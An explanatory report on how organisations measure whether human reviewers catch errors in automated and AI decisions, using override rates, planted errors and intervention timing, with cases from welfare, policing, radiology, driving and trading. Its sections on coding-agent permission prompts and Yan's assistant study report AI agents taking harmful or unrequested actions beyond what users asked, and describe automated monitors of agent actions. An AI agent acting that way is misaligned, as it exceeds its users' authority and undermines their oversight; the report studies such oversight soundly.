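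When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes that the deployer presume the decisions are automated and oversee them accordingly. This seems sensible when reviewers agree with 95% or more of the recommendations, because the deployer is far better placed than anyone else to find out whether they have good reasons to agree.

### Which measures help when combined?

The most useful addition is override accuracy, the share of overrides that were right. To measure it, the agency could ask experienced staff to decide the overridden claims again without seeing what the tool or the caseworker chose. Although March and April had looked identical, the staff would find that 100 of the 198 overrides in March were right (51%) and that none in April were.

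Override accuracy still doesn't reveal the catch rate, because it leaves out the errors that caseworkers approved. The agency has to check some approvals too. Suppose its experienced staff make fresh decisions on 500 of March's 9,802 approved claims and find five mistakes, or 1%. That suggests about 100 missed errors and a catch rate of 50%. But with only five mistakes found, the true number of missed errors could plausibly be as low as 30 or as high as 230, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 77%. Because errors are rare among approvals, a precise estimate requires thousands of checks.

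Appeals are a poor sample, although using them would save an agency this effort because someone has already decided those claims again. They come from people who think they wrongly lost a benefit, since those who wrongly receive one have no reason to complain. Appeals would therefore miss the errors of a caseworker who mistakenly turned refusals into grants.

Comparing individual reviewers takes less work. At 50 files a day, a caseworker clears about 1,000 a month, so the agency needs ten caseworkers for its 10,000 files. If it allocates claims at random, each caseworker will receive about 20 wrong recommendations. With an overall override rate of 1.98%, most caseworkers would make between 11 and 29 overrides in a month by chance alone, so a manager should not conclude much from a count of 14 or 26. But a caseworker with only two overrides has probably missed at least 18 or so errors, and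 one with 60 has probably rejected about 40 correct recommendations.

An average can hide differences between caseworkers. If nine caseworkers approved everything and the tenth made 198 overrides, the agency's overall rate would be the same as in March. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of the Eticas findings, women's VioGén scores may also differ depending on which officer files their case. Random allocation of cases is important for comparing caseworkers fairly. A caseworker who specialises in self-employed claimants may override more often simply because the tool handles those claims badly.

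Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight should also reduce the risks that people introduce by intervening. An agency that sets a target for overrides, or praises caseworkers for making more of them, invites mistakes like those in April. A target for override accuracy encourages too few overrides, because caseworkers can meet it by rejecting only the most blatant errors. The time spent on each file can add context, but a caseworker may spend ten minutes on a claim and still miss the problem.

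### When only disagreement needs a reason

Many systems make it more work to disagree than to agree. Martínez Cristóbal reports, citing Eticas, that VioGén requires officers who disagree with the algorithm to write an additional justification. The article argues that this extra work, on top of heavy workloads, leads officers to accept the calculated risk level. It adds that an official who wrongly overrides a system has to answer for it personally, whereas one who followed the system can point to the protocol. The EDPS also notes that people may hesitate to override a recommendation because it might later prove correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

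These mechanisms are plausible, and the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors is consistent with them. But the 5% figure cannot show how much the writing requirement contributes, because there is no comparable figure for officers who didn't have to write anything.

There is also a good argument for asking for reasons, because a written reason lets a colleague check the override, and having to write one may stop people from acting on a vague hunch. Suppose the benefits agency starts requiring reasons after March. If the extra work discourages half of all overrides, both good and bad, the caseworkers will make 50 good ones and 49 bad ones, or 99 in total. If the rule mainly discourages hunches, they might make 90 good ones and 20 bad ones, or 110 in total. The override rate falls by nearly half in both cases, but in the first, override accuracy stays at 51% and 150 errors are missed, while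 in the second, accuracy rises to 82% and 110 errors are missed.

An agency can keep the benefits of written reasons and remove most of the bias by also requiring a short reason for a random selection of approvals. The software would choose the files and reveal the requirement only after the caseworker had decided, so nobody could avoid the work by agreeing. This takes some time, but it also gives the agency a record it otherwise lacks of why caseworkers accepted recommendations that later proved wrong.

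### Does a falling rate prove automation bias?

Suppose the agency's overrides fall from 198 in March to 149 in September. A critic says the caseworkers have grown complacent, while the vendor says its latest update improved the tool. Both could be right, since people have good reason to pay less attention to a more reliable machine, as Sterz and colleagues point out. The table shows the two explanations separately. In one case, the update halves the tool's errors and the caseworkers review exactly as before. In the other, the tool is unchanged, but the caseworkers' catch rate and false-override rate both fall by a quarter.

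| Measure | March | September, better tool | September, more deferential caseworkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 98 | 99 | 74 |
| Total overrides | 198 | 149 | 149 |
| Override accuracy | 51% | 34% | 50% |
| Errors missed | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| Errors missed per 1,000 approvals | 10 | 5 | 13 |

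The override rate alone can't show whether the tool has improved or the caseworkers have become more deferential, and override accuracy could badly mislead a manager. Accuracy drops to 34% when the tool improves, because the caseworkers have fewer errors to find but still reject correct recommendations at the old rate. It hardly changes when they become more deferential. A manager who looked only at accuracy would therefore worry when the tool had improved and miss the caseworkers' growing deference.

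Errors among approved claims are much more informative, because they become rarer if the tool has improved and more common if the caseworkers have stopped noticing mistakes. If experienced staff checked 2,000 of September's approvals, they would expect to find about 10 errors if the tool had improved and about 25 if the caseworkers had become more deferential. Chance could narrow that gap but would seldom eliminate it. The agency could also test the vendor's assertion without involving the caseworkers, by running the old and new versions of the tool on the same past claims, for which it already knows the right answers.

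The timing of the fall in overrides is weaker evidence of its cause. A sudden drop in the week of an update suggests that the tool changed, while a slow decline over months suggests a change in the people using it. If overrides drop only during busy periods, reviewers may be short of time. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish police officers become less willing to question VioGén as their workload grows, which would reduce overrides at busy times.

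An override rate can change even when the tool's accuracy and the reviewers' attention do not. The June 2025 instruction abolished VioGén's lowest risk level, "not detected", and left four levels, from low to extreme. Previously, an officer who thought the software had missed a real but modest danger could raise a case from "not detected" to "low", which counted as an override. The software now starts at "low", so that override no longer exists. This could have lowered the override rate overnight even if officers worked exactly as before, and a chart spanning that date would combine rates from two different scales.

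RisCanvi's history shows why the vendor's explanation is worth considering. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of the system's creators, told Euronews (2024) that it had changed substantially since 2015. In 2016 it began to distinguish between types of reoffending, which he believes reduced the number of prisoners wrongly classed as likely reoffenders. If he is right, validators had less to correct afterwards, and a fall in overrides would have been a good sign. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but comparing validators' decisions before and after the revision could test his claim.

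A steady decline in VioGén overrides between official revisions would be harder to attribute to a better algorithm. According to the Ministerio del Interior, the system does not learn from its results, and the thresholds between risk levels do not change while it runs. Officers might have been entering better information, or the cases might have become easier to assess, but automation bias and lack of time would be among the most likely explanations.

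## How often do reviewers catch errors known to be there?

An agency can plant known errors, called seeded errors, among real outputs to measure the catch rate directly instead of inferring it from overrides. In recent experiments of this kind, people caught between one in seven and three in five of the planted errors.

Security officers almost never see a real bomb or gun, so many airports routinely insert pre-recorded images of threats into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. This is called threat image projection, and many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that officers who spot a fake get immediate feedback, and that those whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to attend remedial training.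 The EDPS suggests similar "simulated anomalies" for people who oversee automated decisions. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional check on reviewers.

### How to plant an error

The benefits agency would first need errors that resemble the tool's own. It could take them from claims that experienced staff have decided again, including both wrong grants and wrong refusals, in both simple and complicated files. This collection will lack errors that nobody has discovered, so the planted errors will probably be somewhat easier to catch than average. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that even at airports, projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios. An officer who learns to recognise the artefacts will score well without getting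 better at finding guns.

The planted files should then arrive through the normal queue at unpredictable times. Caseworkers can know that the agency runs such tests, as long as they can't tell which files are fake. Planting sixty errors in one afternoon would put everyone on alert, but spreading them over a month would raise the share of wrong recommendations only from 2% to about 2.6%.

No claimant should lose money because of a test. The safest method is to copy old claims, change the personal details and have the software discard whatever the caseworker decides. If the agency instead alters the recommendation on a live claim, the software must issue the correct decision regardless of what the caseworker chooses.

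The agency should record whether the caseworker fixed the planted error, not just whether they changed something. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. At least 13 doctors failed to fix each error, but only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Some doctors must therefore have changed the wording and left the error in. If a log counted every edit as an intervention, those doctors would have been recorded as catching the error.

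Finally, the agency has to measure false overrides, which are rejections of correct recommendations, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It can do this by also planting recommendations it has verified as correct. Suppose caseworkers catch 75% of the errors but reject 4% of the correct recommendations. In a normal month, they would catch 150 of the 200 errors, miss 50, and wrongly reject 392 of the 9,800 correct recommendations. The agency would make 442 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as if it had followed the tool every time. Because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones 49 to one, review at this catch rate reduces wrong decisions only if the false-override rate stays below about 1.5%.

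### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

The coding agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on how well people screen these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

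Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic compared them with "auto mode", an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. It missed 116 others, and testers blocked only six of those, or about 5%. If Anthropic had required approval from both, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% for the check alone to 89.6%.

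Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit would explain the drop well, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned testers to see the command early or late. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start. The benefits agency's caseworkers also handle 50 items a day, although a claim takes minutes and a permission prompt often takes seconds. The agency could test whether its caseworkers tire in the same way by planting errors at random times of day.

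Chance is a minor concern because, with so many testers, the 95% interval around 13.6% runs only from about 12% to 16%. The design is a bigger concern. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't show whether one tester in seven is consistently careful or everyone notices about one dangerous command in seven. An employer should select better reviewers in the first case and redesign the prompts in the second. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so there is no false-override rate to compare with the catch rate.

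Anthropic was also studying its own product, and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review doing badly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts the main conclusion and writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the automated check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

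Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers rely on. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says that auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. This advice is compatible with the experiment, which measured how people ordinarily handle a stream of prompts. But the study did not measure how much better a careful reviewer would do, so it provides no figure to support the advice.

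### Why do users approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of plans?

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use (the earlier article gave 93%). As with the benefits tool, a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate is worrying because people in the experiment approved commands they should have refused.

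The 97% also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (instructions typed directly to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Users behave differently when the agent presents a plan for approval, and reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since plans arrive less often and describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done in a different order, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. To compare the two kinds of approval fairly, someone would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many users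 object.

Developers' own accounts support the idea that careful review of one kind of output doesn't carry over to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users hear of more incidents and also see more approval prompts, which they tire of. Whatever the reason, the finding is discouraging for rules that ask reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

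*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get work done rather than growing trust. A company that treats thousands of past approvals as permission to automate similar actions may therefore be relying on approvals that people gave without much thought.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the harm and because users can choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

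### The same people, different errors

The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a professional software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and wrongly blocked 5.9% of the required ones.

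Catch rates varied widely around the average. Only four of the 34 participants stopped the assistant from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 27 stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling. An experiment that planted only one of these errors would have found human approval either nearly useless or fairly reliable, depending on which it used. Some of the apparent misses may not be mistakes, since a participant might have wanted the phone call.

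Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for each type of action: "allow", "ask" or "never". They mostly chose "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Their block rate for unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually, yet they felt no less in control. An organisation that judges its reviewers by interviews or satisfaction surveys could easily miss this difference.

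### Radiologists who followed, hotline staff who resisted

Two older studies of wrong recommendations seem to contradict each other. One is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), which the EDPS cites as evidence of automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

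Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of the images when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the moderately experienced, accuracy fell from 81% to 25%. The most experienced group, with more than 15 years of practice on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), dropped from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but these radiologists still got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong. (There were only five people in that group.)

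The drop doesn't measure how much wrong advice lowered scores, because nobody read the images without suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores on the other images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 addressed both problems. Ten readers first examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. They had a median of 14 years' practice, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, when the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. They also looked at those images less intently. But when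 the AI raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% unaided.

In the other older study, staff resisted many wrong scores. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen. The accidental errors made this close to a seeded-error test on real cases, which no experimenter could ethically have run.

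Some high-risk calls carried a "mandatory" label, which meant workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers sent 66% of all labelled calls for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations tended to support these decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

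Hotline workers declined to follow 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, and the most experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions, so the gap between the studies is smaller than it first appears. The measures are not equivalent, because some of the mislabelled calls deserved an investigation anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff obeyed the tool blindly, and 43% is a good result by that standard. But 46% is poor compared with the same radiologists' performance when the suggestions were right, which is the comparison Dratsch and colleagues made.

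Some of the difference is probably real, and the best explanation is that hotline workers had independent information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which held the correct values even when the tool was using zeros. The radiologists had only the image and a suggested classification. Anthropic's testers were arguably in an even worse position, since they had to judge a command in a project that wasn't theirs.

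De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that learning to make these decisions before the tool existed helped hotline workers. That can't be enough, because radiologists with 15 years' experience had done the same. It may matter more in some tasks than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans, false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced readers called a scan unremarkable.

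The hotline tool gave a score without explaining it, which may also have been a factor. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have reassured workers so much that they didn't check the records. Other research supports both possibilities. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which radiologists followed manipulated AI advice in 36% of cases, and visual explanations cut that rate by about half. But the EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choice of antidepressant less accurate.

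Neither older study varied the reviewers' access to information, so this explanation remains an inference. The benefits agency could test it by planting some errors that a payslip in the file plainly contradicts and others that depend on a judgement, such as whether two people count as a couple. If caseworkers catch most of the first kind and few of the second, telling them to be more vigilant is unlikely to help much, and they would need better evidence about claims that require judgement.

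### Rare errors may be harder to catch

The experiments also differ in how often the system was wrong.

| Test | Reviewers | Wrong items | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | 14% |
| AI-drafted replies (PcMED Project) | 20 doctors | 4 of 18 | About 33% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
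| Yan, approving every action | 34 members of the public | 7 of 18 | 60% |

People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. The table is consistent with this effect but is weak evidence for it, because the tests differ in so many other ways. Still, an agency whose tool is wrong 2% of the time should be wary of results from an experiment in which the tool tested was wrong 30% of the time.

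This also makes the agency's own tests harder to interpret. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates whether planted targets, besides measuring attention, help people find real ones. If they do, seeding errors could improve review, but the catch rate would be the rate for caseworkers who know they are being tested. An agency that ran the tests for one month and then stopped couldn't assume the rate would last.

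### How much does 45 out of 60 prove?

Suppose the agency plants 60 errors and its caseworkers catch 45, or 75%. Another 60 errors would probably have given a slightly different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

√(catch rate × miss rate ÷ number of planted errors) = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction. The Wilson method, a standard correction for small samples, gives an interval from about 63% to 84%. If the agency repeated the test many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true catch rate about 95% of the time.

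The range makes a large practical difference. The table shows what a 75% catch rate would imply for the agency's 200 monthly errors, depending on how many errors it had planted to measure that rate.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval | Real errors missed each month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% | 22 to 94 |
| 60 | 45 | 63% to 84% | 32 to 74 |
| 300 | 225 | 70% to 80% | 41 to 60 |

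The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for the possibility that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose half of the 60 were simple errors, of which caseworkers caught 29 out of 30, and half were difficult, of which they caught 16 out of 30. If 80% of the tool's real errors are difficult, the catch rate for real errors would be about 62%, which is below the interval. Planting 300 errors in the same proportions would produce a narrower interval around the same misleading 75%. The agency should therefore report the catch rate for each type of error and weight these rates by how common each type is in practice.

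Sixty errors are also too few to rank individual caseworkers. If there were ten caseworkers, each would see about six errors. A caseworker who caught all six could have a true catch rate as low as about 61%, while one who caught three could have a rate as high as 81%. A manager who rewarded the first and disciplined the second might be responding only to chance. If the caseworkers together caught 39 out of 60 in the next round, the drop in their catch rate from 75% to 65% could also easily be due to chance.

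An agency that sets a minimum catch rate also needs to decide how sure it wants to be of meeting it. If the minimum is 70% and caseworkers catch 45 out of 60 errors, their observed rate is 75%, but their true rate could well be 65%. They would have to catch at least 49 for the whole confidence interval to lie above 70%.

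## Do people intervene in time to prevent harm?

A reviewer can recognise an error and still be too late to stop it. The EDPS describes real-time oversight as a critical window in which a person can still step in before an output takes effect, provided that they have enough time to react. To find out whether its reviewers manage this, an organisation has to compare two periods. The intervention window runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. The intervention time is how long people and machines take to respond:

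intervention time = noticing + deciding + acting + the system's response

Oversight prevents the harm only if this sum is shorter than the window.

### Four steps before a payment date

Suppose the benefits agency no longer waits for a caseworker to approve each recommendation. Instead, when the tool recommends ending someone's benefit, payment stops five days later unless a caseworker rejects the recommendation. In one case, the tool misreads a payslip. A caseworker opens the file three days later, notices the mistake, and takes another day to confirm the wages with the employer. Rejecting the recommendation takes a minute, and the payment system takes half a day to process the change. The total is about four and a half days, so the claimant still gets the money.

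If the file had waited four days in the queue, the same caseworker would have done the same work and finished half a day late. Most of the time was spent waiting, which faster reading would not have shortened. More staff could shorten the queue, while direct access to wage records would speed up the decision. The agency can tell which it needs only if its logs timestamp each step.

The measured response time also depends on when the agency starts counting. The misread payslip was in the file from the first day, although nobody had looked. If the agency counts only from when a caseworker opens a file, it leaves out the time the file spent in the queue, and nearly every intervention will look fast.

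### Why the slowest cases matter more than the average

Suppose all 200 of the month's wrong recommendations would stop a payment that should continue, and caseworkers catch 100 of them. They take two days to intervene in 80 cases and eight days in the other 20. The average is 3.2 days, which is within the five-day window, but the 20 people whose cases took eight days still lose a payment, even though the agency counts those cases as "caught".

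The agency could cut the average to 2.4 days by handling the 80 quick cases in one day instead of two, but this would prevent no additional harm because those claimants were already safe. Handling the 20 slow cases in four days instead of eight would produce the same average and protect all 20 claimants. A manager who watched only the average couldn't tell which improvement the agency had made.

The average also leaves out the 100 errors that nobody caught, since they have no intervention time at all. A better measure is the share of all errors that reviewers stop within the window:

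timely catch rate = catch rate × share of catches made in time = 50% × 80% = 40%

Oversight at the agency therefore prevents 80 harms, corrects 20 late and misses 100. The late corrections should be counted separately, because those claimants get their money but may have missed the rent in the meantime.

### Under two minutes a file

Queues form when files arrive faster than people can review them. With ten caseworkers, the agency had about nine minutes for each file. Suppose budget cuts leave two caseworkers with 280 hours a month between them:

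280 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 10,000 files = 1.68 minutes per file

That leaves 101 seconds to open each file, read it, compare it with the rules and record a decision, with no time set aside for phone calls or meetings. Spending nine minutes on each file would take 1,500 hours.

The caseworkers could instead spend three minutes on each file. They would review 5,600 files, and the other 4,400 recommendations, about 88 of them wrong, would take effect without review. The files they reviewed would contain about 112 errors. To match the 80 harms they prevent by rushing through every file, they would have to catch 71% of those errors in time. The agency could test whether they do by planting errors in files reviewed at each speed. The required rate would be lower if the agency could pick out the riskiest files for them to read first.

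Even at 101 seconds a file, reviewers keep up only if the files arrive evenly. At that speed, two people working seven-hour days can review about 500 files a day. If they normally receive that many and an extra 500 arrive one Monday, every later file waits a day longer until fewer files arrive or someone helps.

The agency can also decide who loses out when reviews are delayed. If payments continued until a caseworker had reviewed the recommendation, a backlog would cost the agency money but wouldn't leave entitled claimants without income. The agency would need a different safeguard for new applicants, who receive nothing while they wait.

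Very quick reviews raise the opposite concern. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims where the treatment didn't match Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed off on the rejections in batches.

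Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. It said the process covered common, low-cost tests and procedures, and denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment. If so, a wrong rejection would usually lead to an unexpected bill rather than a missed treatment. But Cigna didn't explain in its reply what a doctor could check in 1.2 seconds. These reviews would do very well if judged only on timeliness, because every doctor acted before the insurer refused payment. An organisation therefore needs to know how long a competent review takes, as well as when it must be finished.

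### Two to four seconds in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used vehicle data and video to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

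| Seconds before impact | The vehicle | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, but the software classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, which brings her into an attentive driver's normal view | Still looking down |
| About 2 | Reaches the last point at which full braking would stop it in time | Still looking down |
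| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, so braking had to begin at least that long before the impact. The operator looked up about a second too late to stop the car, even with instant reactions, and the alert came almost a second after that.

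The operator had been streaming a video on a phone throughout the trip. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had tools to supervise its operators but did not use them adequately. Footage from one of these tools, a camera facing into the car, showed that the operator spent 34% of the driving time looking down.

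In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, one glance had lasted 26.5 seconds. Nobody was crossing then, but if someone had been, the glance would have used up all the time available to intervene. Uber's accident record would not show that an operator was too slow until a hazard coincided with a long glance, but Uber could have learned this earlier from the footage, particularly by looking for each operator's longest glances instead of averaging them.

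The software's design made matters worse. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. An alert at that point would have come too late for the car to stop, though it might have reduced the speed of the impact. To have a real chance, the operator would have needed an alert seconds earlier, while the software was still switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Alerting that early would probably have caused many more false alarms.

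The EDPS warns that an automated system may not hand over control in an unusual situation, because it may have no mechanism for doing so. The EDPS suggests that a tool for assessing welfare claims should alert a person if, for example, someone's income records conflict with what they declared. At the benefits agency, such an alert on the first day could eliminate most of the three-day wait in the queue. An alert is much less useful to a driver who has two seconds to respond, because noticing it takes up some of that time.

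Uber later phased out the braking delay, allowed its software to brake hard even if that would only make a crash less severe, and kept the emergency braking built in by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, switched on. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard system might have prevented the collision or reduced its severity. When there are only a few seconds to react, this kind of automatic protection is a more credible safeguard than a person who has been watching an uneventful road.

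### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had much longer to react when its trading system failed on 1 August 2012. The system was ordinary automated software, not AI, but its staff faced the same problem. According to the US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market even though other traders had already filled them. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million on the unwanted shares.

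Starting at about 8:01 that morning, well before any of those trades, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent the entire loss. But it hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. An organisation that counted only the warnings people noticed would conclude that its chance to intervene began at 9:30.

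As the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up but couldn't quickly tell where they were coming from. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits for each account, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Deciding what to do was even harder because Knight had no procedure for such incidents, including when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

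Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which reactivated the faulty old code there too. A measure of the time to first action would have counted this as a response, so when harm grows by the minute, it is more useful to measure the time until the harm stops.

Knight also had no control that automatically blocked further orders when the account in which the shares accumulated went over its $2 million limit. The SEC found that the firm's controls were inadequate, and Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

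The benefits agency could set a similar limit and connect it to the payment system. Suppose the tool normally recommends ending 50 benefits a day. If it recommends ending 300 one morning, the software could hold all 300 recommendations and alert a manager. Claimants would continue to be paid while the manager worked out whether the recommendations were wrong. The agency would need to test the hold in advance and tell staff who may lift it.

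### Did prompt responses to sepsis alerts save lives?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often have hours to act. An AI tool called TREWS monitors hospital records and alerts staff when a patient may be developing it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield et al., 2022) reports response times for 31,591 alerts at five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation within an hour for 53% of the alerts, within three hours for 73% and eventually for 89%. The remaining 11%, about 3,500 alerts, never received one, so an average response time would leave them out. Staff may still have treated some of those patients without opening the alert page.

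Roy Adams and colleagues published the main study of TREWS's effect on patients in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. It covered 6,877 people with sepsis whom the tool had flagged before they received antibiotics. Staff confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them, and those patients were less likely to die in hospital than the other 2,657. Healthcare Dive reports that Bayesian Health, which markets the technology, puts the reduction at 18%.

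The difference doesn't prove that confirming an alert quickly saved lives. Doctors who already suspected sepsis may have been quicker both to confirm the alert and to begin treatment. Complicated cases and crowded wards could have slowed other doctors and made their patients more likely to die. Either way, patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly would have done better even if the alerts had no effect.

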